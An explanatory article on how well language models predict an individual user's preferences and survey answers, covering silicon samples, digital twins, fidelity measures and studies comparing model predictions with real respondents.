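# How well can an AI predict one user's preferences? Limits for personalized alignment

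## What does it mean to predict one person's preferences?

Personalized alignment is the attempt to make an AI system behave as its particular user would want, whereas standard training aims at what people in general, or the developer, would want. To suit an answer to a user, an assistant has to predict what that user would prefer, usually without anyone having asked them that exact question. Much of the evidence on how accurate these predictions are comes from surveys. Researchers have a language model answer a questionnaire as a specific real person, then compare its answers with that person's own.

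A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). It writes by picking one of the probable words, adding it to the text and repeating. The text so far is called the context, and small changes to it can greatly change which words are likely. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely; after "Can you eat", the reverse is true. A persona is a description of a person, placed in the context so that the model answers as that person would. Using a persona that contains only facts such as age, sex, education, country or party is called demographic prompting. When the persona contains a detailed record of one real person, the result is called a digital twin.

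A persona doesn't change the model itself, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples. For assistants, those examples are often preference data, which record which of two or more responses to the same request people liked better, or the score they gave each one. Developers can use this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how much people would like them, and then use its scores to train or steer the assistant. A pooled reward model learns from many people's preferences together and has no information about who is asking, while a personalized one gives scores that depend on the user.

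### Models as survey respondents

This subject draws on two lines of research. The older one began with a paper by Argyle and colleagues, posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. They turned the answers of thousands of participants in large US surveys into short first-person backstories, one per participant ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative", and so on), and had GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, continue from each one. They called the resulting artificial respondents, one for each human, a silicon sample.

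When a prompt doesn't specify a voter's background *B*, GPT-3's prediction of the vote *V* reflects both *P(V|B)*, how people of each background vote, and *P(B)*, how common each background is in internet text. *P(B)* is badly skewed. Taking the backstories from a nationally representative survey replaces it with a sound distribution, so the model only has to get *P(V|B)* right. Argyle and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces such links between background and attitude across many groups.

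"Out of One, Many" reports three tests of how well GPT-3 can simulate human survey respondents. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged its lists alongside lists by human respondents. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The second test compared simulated and real respondents' votes in presidential elections. Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the simulated vote in 2012, against 40.4% among real respondents. Donald Trump received 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. In the third test, GPT-3 received a participant's answers to eleven questions and supplied the twelfth. The associations between pairs of answers were close in strength to those in the human data.

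The vote study also compared each artificial voter with its human original, and the two agreed in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. This is limited evidence that the model can predict individuals, because the backstories included party and ideology, which come close to settling the vote for most Americans. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, whose backstories were less informative, it was 59% and 62% in two of the years and 53%, barely better than chance, in 2020. Argyle and colleagues wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, and they said they did not check whether the answers in the third study matched person by person.

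Others quickly adopted the idea. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes product teams that query artificial users to decide which features to build, and marketers who pre-test messages on them. It also traces the criticism that soon followed, including findings that model answers misrepresent subgroups and change with the order and labelling of the options. Models have had mixed results in predicting group averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work by Maier and colleagues on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which a model ranked the products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people do when asked twice. It also cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt didn't name the country and a moderate 0.52 when it did.

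### Assistants fitted to one user

The other line of research starts from the assistant. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on PRISM, one of the few datasets suited to this research. In the original study, 1,500 people in 75 countries gave their demographic details, described in two to five sentences how they would like an AI to behave, and wrote a statement of their values. They then talked with several language models and gave the responses more than 68,000 ratings on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM therefore contains, for the same people, most of the kinds of data that anyone has proposed using for personalization: demographics, written wishes, past conversations and past ratings.

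A developer can use such material in two broad ways. The first is to turn it into a description and put that in the prompt, as with a persona, except that the model addresses the person described instead of playing them. The second is to fine-tune the model. In the version that Kirk and colleagues tested, each user has a learned set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model favours the responses that this user rated higher. The system then puts those numbers before each new request from that user.

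Deployed assistants typically take the first route, as Kirk and colleagues observe, while much research pursues the second. Most of that research doesn't involve real users. It usually relies on a simulated user, a language model given a persona, to pick the response its human counterpart would supposedly prefer. Studies that do this depend on the silicon sample, and on the property that Argyle and colleagues declined to claim for it.

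OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users write custom instructions themselves, while memory builds up over conversations. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists similar sources for Gemini: the user's own instructions, past chats, and connected services including Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, all optional. A person's emails and photos are often many times larger than even a million-token context, so Google's system selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant before the model answers. In November 2026 Google began to show users a summary of what Gemini has stored, with entries they can correct or delete. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary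 is sorted under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.

Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes written instructions, which apply to a whole account or a single project, and styles, which govern tone and format. Claude also stores topics from past chats, such as the user's role, projects, and preferred ways of working and communicating. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in to having these stored.

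That default covers nearly the same attributes as the backstories of the first silicon samples, which used race, gender, ideology, party and churchgoing. Most research on personalized fine-tuning uses ratings of earlier responses, but none of the three companies lists such ratings as a source. Their products mainly have what users wrote, to the assistant or elsewhere, and records of what they did. Results from demographic personas or from ratings may therefore apply only partly to these products.

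### Matching the average, the spread or the person

Whether any of this works depends on what counts as success. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, supply definitions that serve for both lines of research. Call each question an item. A person's answer is then the sum of two parts:

answer = item mean + deviation

The item mean is the average human answer to a question, and a person's deviation is how far their answer is from that average. Predictions have item-mean fidelity if their average for each question equals the human average. They have distributional fidelity if their distribution also has the same spread and shape as that of the human answers. They have individual fidelity if, in addition, each person's predicted deviation matches their actual deviation.

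An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and there are three sets of predictions for their ratings.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Same guess for all | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
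| Right spread, right people | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 0 |

All three sets get the average right, so a pollster who wanted only the average could use any of them. A pollster who wanted to know how divided the public is could use either of the last two. But someone acting on behalf of Person 1 would be badly served by the set that predicts strong support when Person 1 has little.

To separate the levels, Ahn and colleagues take all the predictions for one question and randomly reassign them among the people. The average, spread and shape of the predictions stay the same, but the link between prediction and person is lost. A score that shuffling cannot change is therefore no evidence about individuals. They also ran the test on real predictions from a model that had received detailed records of 1,728 people. In 10,000 reshuffles, the share of variation in people's deviations that the predictions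 accounted for never reached a hundredth of its original value. The original value was small, but the test shows that it came from the personas and not from chance.

In the table, the constant guess has half the mean error of the predictions that reproduce the variety among people but assign it to the wrong individuals. A researcher who looks only at mean error will therefore prefer the constant guess, even though it contains no information about anyone.

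The same terms apply to an assistant if the item is a pair of possible responses to one request and a person's answer is the response they prefer. The item mean is then the share of people who prefer, say, the shorter response. If that share is 70%, a pooled reward model that has learned it perfectly will favour the shorter response every time. It will be right for seven users in ten, but it can't identify the other three. An assistant meant to suit its own user needs individual fidelity, at least on questions where people differ.

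### What the published studies checked

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, posted or published since January 2023, that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. They classed 61 as favourable to the practice and 16 as critical. Of the favourable papers, 52 reported empirical work, and the reviewers recorded the most demanding check in each. In 35, that check covered only item means, the average answers to each question. Another 11 tested distributions, and only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

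The reviewers coded strictly, counting a paper as individual-level only if it scored predictions within each participant over more than one answer. The vote study by Argyle and colleagues is among the 35 because it matched a single answer per person, so some of the 35 did look at individuals in a more limited way. The figure of 6 also leaves out the critical papers, several of which tested individual prediction and found it weak. The reviewers also added some papers by hand after their systematic search, and they say that the pool does not represent the whole field. The count is best read as a description of how supporters have argued for simulated respondents. It is still striking, because many of the proposed uses, especially digital twins, need the kind of fidelity that the supporters tested least.

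The six include Park and colleagues' simulations of about 1,000 people from long interviews, and the digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built from some 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. One of the six predicts physiological measurements instead of opinions. All six average an error or agreement measure over many answers, and none reports how well predicting the item mean for everybody would score.

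Jia and colleagues, who wrote one of the six papers, deliberately left that comparison out because it requires the human answers to the questions being tested, which someone using a simulation in practice would not have. This objection is fair when choosing a forecasting method, but much weaker when testing whether a simulation can tell one person from another, because a guess that is identical for every participant can score well on all six papers' measures.

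## Why can a model match a group and still miss its members?

A demographic persona places a person in a group. The more the group's members disagree, the less the persona narrows down that person's answer.

### Variation between groups and within them

Statisticians measure disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean. When a population divides into groups, its variance splits exactly into two parts:

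total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The between-group part is the variance that would remain if everybody gave their own group's average answer. The within-group part is the average variance among members of the same group. Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group part divided by the total variance. It is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but members of the same group all give the same answer.

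Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to a question. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each group's average is 0.2 from the overall average of 0.6, so the between-group variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of yes answers. This is 0.16 in group A and 0.24 in group B, so the average within-group variance is 0.20. Eta-squared is therefore 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or about 17%. Even with a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups, five sixths of the variance is among people in the same group.

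Real groups often differ less than that. Chen and colleagues calculated eta-squared from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in confidence in banks. Combining many facts helps, but can still leave most of the variation unexplained. *Answering the persona, not the person* used data from 14,000 respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, with personas that included country and personal values. The facts in those personas accounted for 19.2% of the variance in answers to 15 attitude questions. The rest was disagreement among people with similar profiles and noise in people's own answers.

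### The best possible guess from given facts

If a predictor knows only certain facts *x* about a person and has to name one answer, it can't do better than the most common answer among people with the same facts. It will be right as often as that answer occurs, which gives a limit:

best accuracy = average over people of the largest *P*(answer | *x*)

In the example, 80% of group A answers yes and 60% of group B answers no. A model that receives only a user's group is most accurate when it predicts that group's most common answer, which is right 70% of the time overall. A more capable model given the same information cannot do better.

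Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define this limit for any measure of error. They call the error that remains under the ideal rule irreducible, though knowing more facts may reduce it. They note that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock goes up or down, but dismal in predicting the movement of a planet. To estimate the limit, they find the best single prediction for all cases with the same combination of facts, which requires many cases per combination. This can work for a few coarse demographic facts, but not for long interviews, since no two people give the same one.

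They then score a model by its completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

In the two-group example, the naive guess of yes for everyone is wrong 40% of the time and the ideal rule 30%. A model that is wrong 33% of the time would be 70% complete, even though its 67% accuracy looks unimpressive. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete on their data, while the best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete. Low accuracy can therefore result from the facts available to the model rather than the model itself, in which case the remedy is to collect different facts.

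### A faithful simulation guesses badly

Suppose a simulator reproduces both groups' answer rates exactly, answering yes with probability 0.8 for each member of group A and 0.4 for each member of group B. In group A, its answer matches the real person's when both are yes (0.8 × 0.8) or both are no (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time. In group B, the answers match 52% of the time. The average is 60%, no better than answering yes for everyone, so the simulator is 0% complete by the measure above even though it matches both groups exactly.

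| | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Yes overall | Right about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 40% | 60% | |
| Yes for everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Draw from each group's distribution | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Each group's majority answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Majority answers, adjusted to fit the total | 100% | 20% | 60% | 68% |

Giving everyone their group's majority answer achieves the maximum accuracy of 70%, but it leaves out the fifth of group A who would say no and the two fifths of group B who would say yes. The last row gives a random fifth of group B a yes, just enough to make the overall total correct, and loses only 2 points of accuracy. Most of the accuracy loss therefore comes from getting each group right, not the population total. The total can be correct even when the groups are wrong, since the simulated groups in the last row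 are 80 points apart and the real ones 40.

This conflict extends beyond yes-or-no questions. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a general version of it for image restoration, where a program estimates an original picture from a degraded one. The same mathematics applies when a model estimates a person's answer from a persona. If the input leaves the answer open, minimising error doesn't reliably reproduce the true distribution of answers, whichever measure of error is used. It can do so in a particular case, but an arbitrarily small change to that case can make it fail.

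In one example, the true value is −1, 0 or 1, and a program has to estimate it from a reading with random noise added. The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average, often something like 0.3, which is never the true value. Choosing the most likely value instead always gives −1, 0 or 1, but if 0 is rare enough, the program never chooses it. With the noise in this example, that happens even when 0 is the true value a fifth of the time.

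*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) explains that drawing answers from the exact distribution gives twice the smallest possible squared error. In the two-group example, predicting 0.8 and 0.4 gives a mean squared error of 0.20, and drawing yes or no with those probabilities gives 0.40. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they fill gaps in their data. In an example from *Imputation is not prediction*, a textbook section, filling each gap with a regression's best estimate gave a typical error of 0.725, and adding random variation to the estimate gave 1.025. The square of the second figure is about twice the square of the first. But the textbook warns against using the best estimates alone, because identical estimates make the completed data look more orderly than reality and bias the conclusions.

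Ordinary assistant training appears to push models towards the most likely answer. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions for questions on which most people agree and worsened them for questions on which people are divided. This was partly because tuned models put their probability on fewer answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 means giving every option an equal share and 100 means an exact match. SimBench pools each group's answers before scoring, so the perfect simulator in the table would score 100 even though it would be right about only 60% of people.

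Adjusting a model's answers to match a group can also make them less accurate for individuals. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had digital twins fill in personality questionnaires, then adjusted the twins' answers to fit the human distribution, partly by random assignment. The adjusted answers matched the real individuals less well, regardless of the model used or the amount of information in the persona.

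In the European Social Survey study, two real models guessed individuals' answers better than a faithful simulation would, but worse than their information allowed. The typical answer for a person's profile, as estimated from the human data, had a correlation of 0.44 with that person's actual answer (a correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated). This is the square root of the 19.2% of variance that the profile accounts for. A simulator drawing from the exact distribution for each profile would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with the person's answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.28, and GPT-5-mini 0.26. Their answers were also more closely correlated with the profile's typical answer (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers were (0.44), which is roughly what we would expect from a rule for guessing rather than a sample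 of people.

### Two questions about vaccines

Huang and Lee measured both kinds of accuracy under different prompts in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026). They gave three models the sex, age, education, family income, religion and party identification of each of 340 respondents from the 2022 General Social Survey. The models then predicted how much each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale. The six versions of the prompt varied where party appeared in the profile and whether the profile was written as casual prose addressed to "you" or as a formal survey record.

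As a benchmark, Huang and Lee fitted an ordered logit, a standard regression that estimates the probability of each step on an ordered scale, to the same six facts. They took the most likely step as its prediction and always fitted it without the respondents being predicted. The regression still had an advantage over the models because it learned from other people's answers to the same question, which the models did not see. It is therefore best used to gauge how much information the six facts contain about a person's answer.

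They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the real answers. For the distribution they used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. With the basic prompt, the results for vaccine safety were:

| | Kappa (higher is better) | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Variance relative to real answers |
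|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Claude agreed best with individual respondents, but Gemini came closest to the overall distribution of answers. Claude's distribution was poor because it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4% did. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. A quarter of respondents chose the neutral option, but no model predicted that more than 5% would.

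The six facts were better predictors of confidence in federal oversight, on which the parties were further apart. Among Democrats, 70% had a great deal of confidence, compared with 18% of Republicans. The ordered logit reached a kappa of 0.48 and a distance of 0.08. Gemini's kappa was close, at 0.43, and its distance was 0.18.

Changing the prompt raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, though often by too little to distinguish from chance. On federal oversight, the formal version raised Claude's kappa by 0.046, averaged over the positions of party, but moved its predicted distribution 0.036 points further from the real one. The same change moved the predicted distributions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini closer to the real one.

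Even Claude's gain in kappa did not come from smaller errors, since its mean squared error rose slightly. The explanation lies in the formula:

kappa = 1 − mean squared error / error expected from unrelated predictions

The expected error grows when predictions are more spread out, so a model can raise its kappa by spreading them. In the two-group example, predicting 0.8 and 0.4 gives a kappa of 0.29. Predicting each group's majority answer instead raises kappa to 0.40, but it also raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.30. Of the 23 increases in kappa that Huang and Lee observed, 8 came with a larger mean squared error.

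The study is weak evidence that the two kinds of accuracy must conflict. It covers two questions and 340 people, and only 2 of its 24 comparisons showed a clearly worse distribution, while 15 showed a clearly better one. These results are still consistent with the mathematics, because a predictor has to give up one kind of accuracy for the other only when it is close to the best possible. Most of the models still had room to improve on both. On vaccine safety, for example, the ordered logit beat all three models on both measures.

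### Why common scores flatter a model

Kappa at least gives no credit to a predictor that makes the same predictions for everyone, but several popular scores do. The simplest is closeness, which is 100 minus the average error for answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose two people answer three questions whose average answers are 20, 50 and 80.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
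| Ruth | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Omar | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 20 | 50 | 80 |

If two people's answers are always 20 points apart, predicting their average for both is off by 10 points every time and scores 90 for closeness. Across the 133 questions from recent studies that Ahn and colleagues analysed, predicting other people's average answer scored 76.9.

Correlations can mislead in the same way, depending on what you calculate them across. One kind compares a single person's predicted and real answers across questions. The average has a correlation of 0.93 for both Ruth and Omar, because it correctly predicts that each will give their lowest answer to question 1 and their highest to question 3. Even a predictor that swaps Ruth's and Omar's answers has a correlation of 0.74 for each of them.

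The other kind takes a single question and compares predictions with answers across people, so only this kind shows whether a model can tell Ruth from Omar. The mixed-up predictor now gets −1 on every question, the worst possible result. The average gets no correlation, because it predicts the same answer for everyone.

In Ahn and colleagues' data, correlations across questions averaged 0.35 for a language model that had a detailed record of each person, and 0.415 for other people's average answers. Zhang and Ma report correlations both across questions and across people for digital twins on 17 decision-making tasks. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce. On the personality questionnaires, correcting the average of each question nearly eliminated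 the error in mean trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people, because adding the same amount to everyone's prediction doesn't change how people rank.

Ahn and colleagues point out that two research teams reached opposite conclusions about the same set of digital twins because they scored them differently. Toubia and colleagues, who built the twins, judged them by closeness and found that they did well. Peng and colleagues gave the twins questions from 19 new studies and calculated correlations across people. These averaged about 0.2, so they concluded that the twins were poor at telling people apart. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first team's test, the twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which participants had reproduced their own earlier answers, while predicting the average for everyone reached 92.6%.

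## How well do language models predict a single person's answers?

Researchers have tested personas ranging from five demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. More detailed personas usually give better predictions, but how much better depends on what the model has to predict.

### Demographic facts alone

Chen and colleagues tested demographic prompting on two surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and gun permits, and gave the models seven facts about each respondent: age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. They also took 16 questions from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries, and gave the models each person's age group, sex, education, country and urban or rural residence. Four models predicted the answers of about 100 people per question: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude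 Sonnet 4.6, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers compared the models with a demographic lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among people with the same facts. If too few people share all of the facts, the table uses a broader group, and finally everyone. They also compared them with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each answer from all the facts together. They fitted both methods on half of the respondents and used them to predict the other half's answers.

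On the US survey, the best model got 58.9% of answers exactly right, the same as the lookup table, while the regression got 62.2%. The smaller Llama got about 50%. On the world survey, the table got 38.8% and the models got between 17.0% and 27.7%. Exact matching is a harsh test because many of the world survey's questions have ten-point scales. When Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses, the models still did worse, but the gap was much smaller. The best model was off by 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

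Like Huang and Lee's benchmark, the table and the regression had the advantage of learning from real answers to each question. Still, the regression's lead on the US survey shows that no model used all the information in the seven facts.

The same models reproduced the overall distribution of answers quite well. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. When the prompt asked for the probability of each answer, the divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 on the US survey and 0.037 to 0.046 on the world survey. The world survey range leaves out the smaller Llama, which gave unusable output 85% of the time.

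Predictions for individuals also changed with the order of the answer options, which shouldn't matter. Reversing the order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the US survey. On the world survey, it changed 14% of Sonnet's and 23% of Haiku's. For comparison, 1% to 3% of predictions on the US survey changed between two runs of an identical prompt.

### A person's own earlier answers

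A person's earlier answers can distinguish them from someone with the same demographics. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that turned World Values Survey answers into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". GPT-4o then predicted which statements fit each of 800 people. It was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with demographics and 63.5% with 200 of the person's own statements. With only 50 statements it scored 60.6%, about the same as with demographics. Adding demographics to the statements made no significant difference.

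None of this beat choosing the most common statement worldwide, which was right 65.0% of the time. But the 200 statements did contain useful information, because a simpler method that used them was right 73.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found the survey respondents whose statements overlapped most with the person's and took the majority choice among them. Like the lookup table, this method needs other people's answers to the same question.

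*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected more varied records. In three rounds of surveys, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other things. The researchers set aside 88 of the questions, which came from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's remaining answers to create a digital twin of that person. About two weeks after the third round, the participants answered the 88 questions again so that the researchers could measure test-retest agreement (how often people give the same answer when asked again).

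Accuracy in this study measures how close a prediction is to the person's actual answer, with yes-or-no answers counted as entirely right or entirely wrong. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again and 59.2% for random guesses. The researchers also reported the twins' score as a share of people's own, about 88%, but random guesses reach 72% on that measure. The twins' score was a little over halfway between random guessing and people's own consistency.

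Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen combinations of model, format and prompt, which scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. They did not test twins that had only demographics, so their result doesn't show how much the hundreds of other answers contributed. On some questions, the twins failed to distinguish between people. In one choice between two lotteries, every twin picked the safer option, while the participants were split. The journal version, *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), suggests treating these early scores as a lower bound, since others may find better ways to build twins.

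### Nineteen new studies of the same people

A larger group, including four of the six people who built the twins, then tested them on much less familiar material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The group invited the original participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, this time with the person's complete record, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt. The researchers registered the outcomes and the basic scores in advance.

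They compared the full record with a persona containing 14 demographic facts, an empty persona, and random answers. Accuracy again means closeness, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations are across people.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The empty persona has a correlation above zero because some studies showed participants different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

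Predictions made with 500 answers about a person were hardly more accurate than predictions made with none, and the difference in accuracy between using the full record and using demographics could easily be chance. The full record was clearly better than the alternatives when measured by correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But the average correlation was low, at 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

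Peng and colleagues give an example of how a full record can improve correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control on a seven-point scale, one at 2 and the other at 4. Demographic personas might predict 3 for both, while full records might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the full records put the two people in the right order. For the outcome this example is based on, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. When the error is the same for everyone, as with the full records in the example, a few real answers from other people would be enough to correct it.

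To find out whether the weak results came from the model or the records, the researchers gave the same records to XGBoost, a standard prediction method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost also learned from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the records contained little information about these outcomes, although a method with more data might have found more. By contrast, a simple method extracted far more information from Jiang and colleagues' records than GPT-4o did.

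Measured by correlation, the twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people's answers, even though the twins needed no such answers. That could be valuable for an assistant, which often faces requests that nobody has rated before. Measured by accuracy, however, the twins only matched XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers.

### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) used interviews instead. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, following a script sociologists wrote for an earlier project. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing, and based its follow-up questions on their answers. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for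 real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

In the 2024 version of this work, GPT-4o had the whole transcript in its prompt and predicted 68.85% of a person's survey answers correctly on average. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers after two weeks. The often-quoted 85% accuracy is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On that ratio, simulations given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and those given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 70%.

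In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper and replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. They also examined how much the interview overlapped with the survey, which Peng and colleagues had said was impossible to judge from the earlier version. A language model screened all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question, people checked the results, and the researchers removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. The new results for the survey were:

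| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added only 1.1 points to a guess that ignores the person. The interview added 10.1 points, half the gap between that guess and people's consistency with their own answers. The interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap. The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that, unlike Claude, had been trained on participants' answers to these questions.

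When the model saw only a person's answers to the rest of the survey, excluding the questions it was predicting, it did about as well as when it saw only the interview. Interviews were more useful for predicting answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were more useful for questions about attitudes.

For about one survey question in ten, the model could find the answer in the interview because the participant had stated it while talking about something else. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model some basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

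Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript, accuracy was 68.7%. This is encouraging for assistants that store short notes about their users, at least if the notes cover the right subjects.

Richer records also helped predict personality scores. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average score. Interviews reduced the error to 0.57, survey answers to 0.49, and both together to 0.47. Participants' own scores differed by 0.30 between the two occasions.

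There was no such gain in the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with someone, or whether to trust or cooperate with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews were off by 0.28 on average, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. The error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers together, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks, so more accurate predictions were possible.

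The fine-tuned model had a smaller error on the games (0.24), but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. The score is mean absolute error, which the median minimises, so guessing the median for everyone can beat guessing the mean. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

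### Records that already exist

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got strong results from existing data. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. The data included 38 basic facts about each person and answers to up to 911 usable questions. The researchers randomly chose 728 of these questions for the personas and kept the other 183 for testing. They used three open models small enough to run on a single processor.

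Their accuracy measure resembles the one Peng and colleagues used, except that it counts only exact matches for questions whose answers have no natural order. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. That correlation is about three times the average in the 19 studies. In one comparison, Qwen 3's accuracy was 65% to 66% with an empty persona, 70.6% with the basic facts and 76.2% with the full record.

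The full record helped most on the questions the model was otherwise most likely to get wrong. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the test questions by the model's accuracy with the empty persona. Moving from basic facts to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest. The last quarter of the record added little. Starting with the questions on which people differed most worked no better than adding questions at random.

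Replacing the full record of questions and answers with a written summary lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by 9.8 points. One participant had answered "Does not apply at all" to a question about getting annoyed by others, but the summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer. Summaries lowered accuracy much less in the other studies, perhaps because they kept more of the information needed to answer the test questions.

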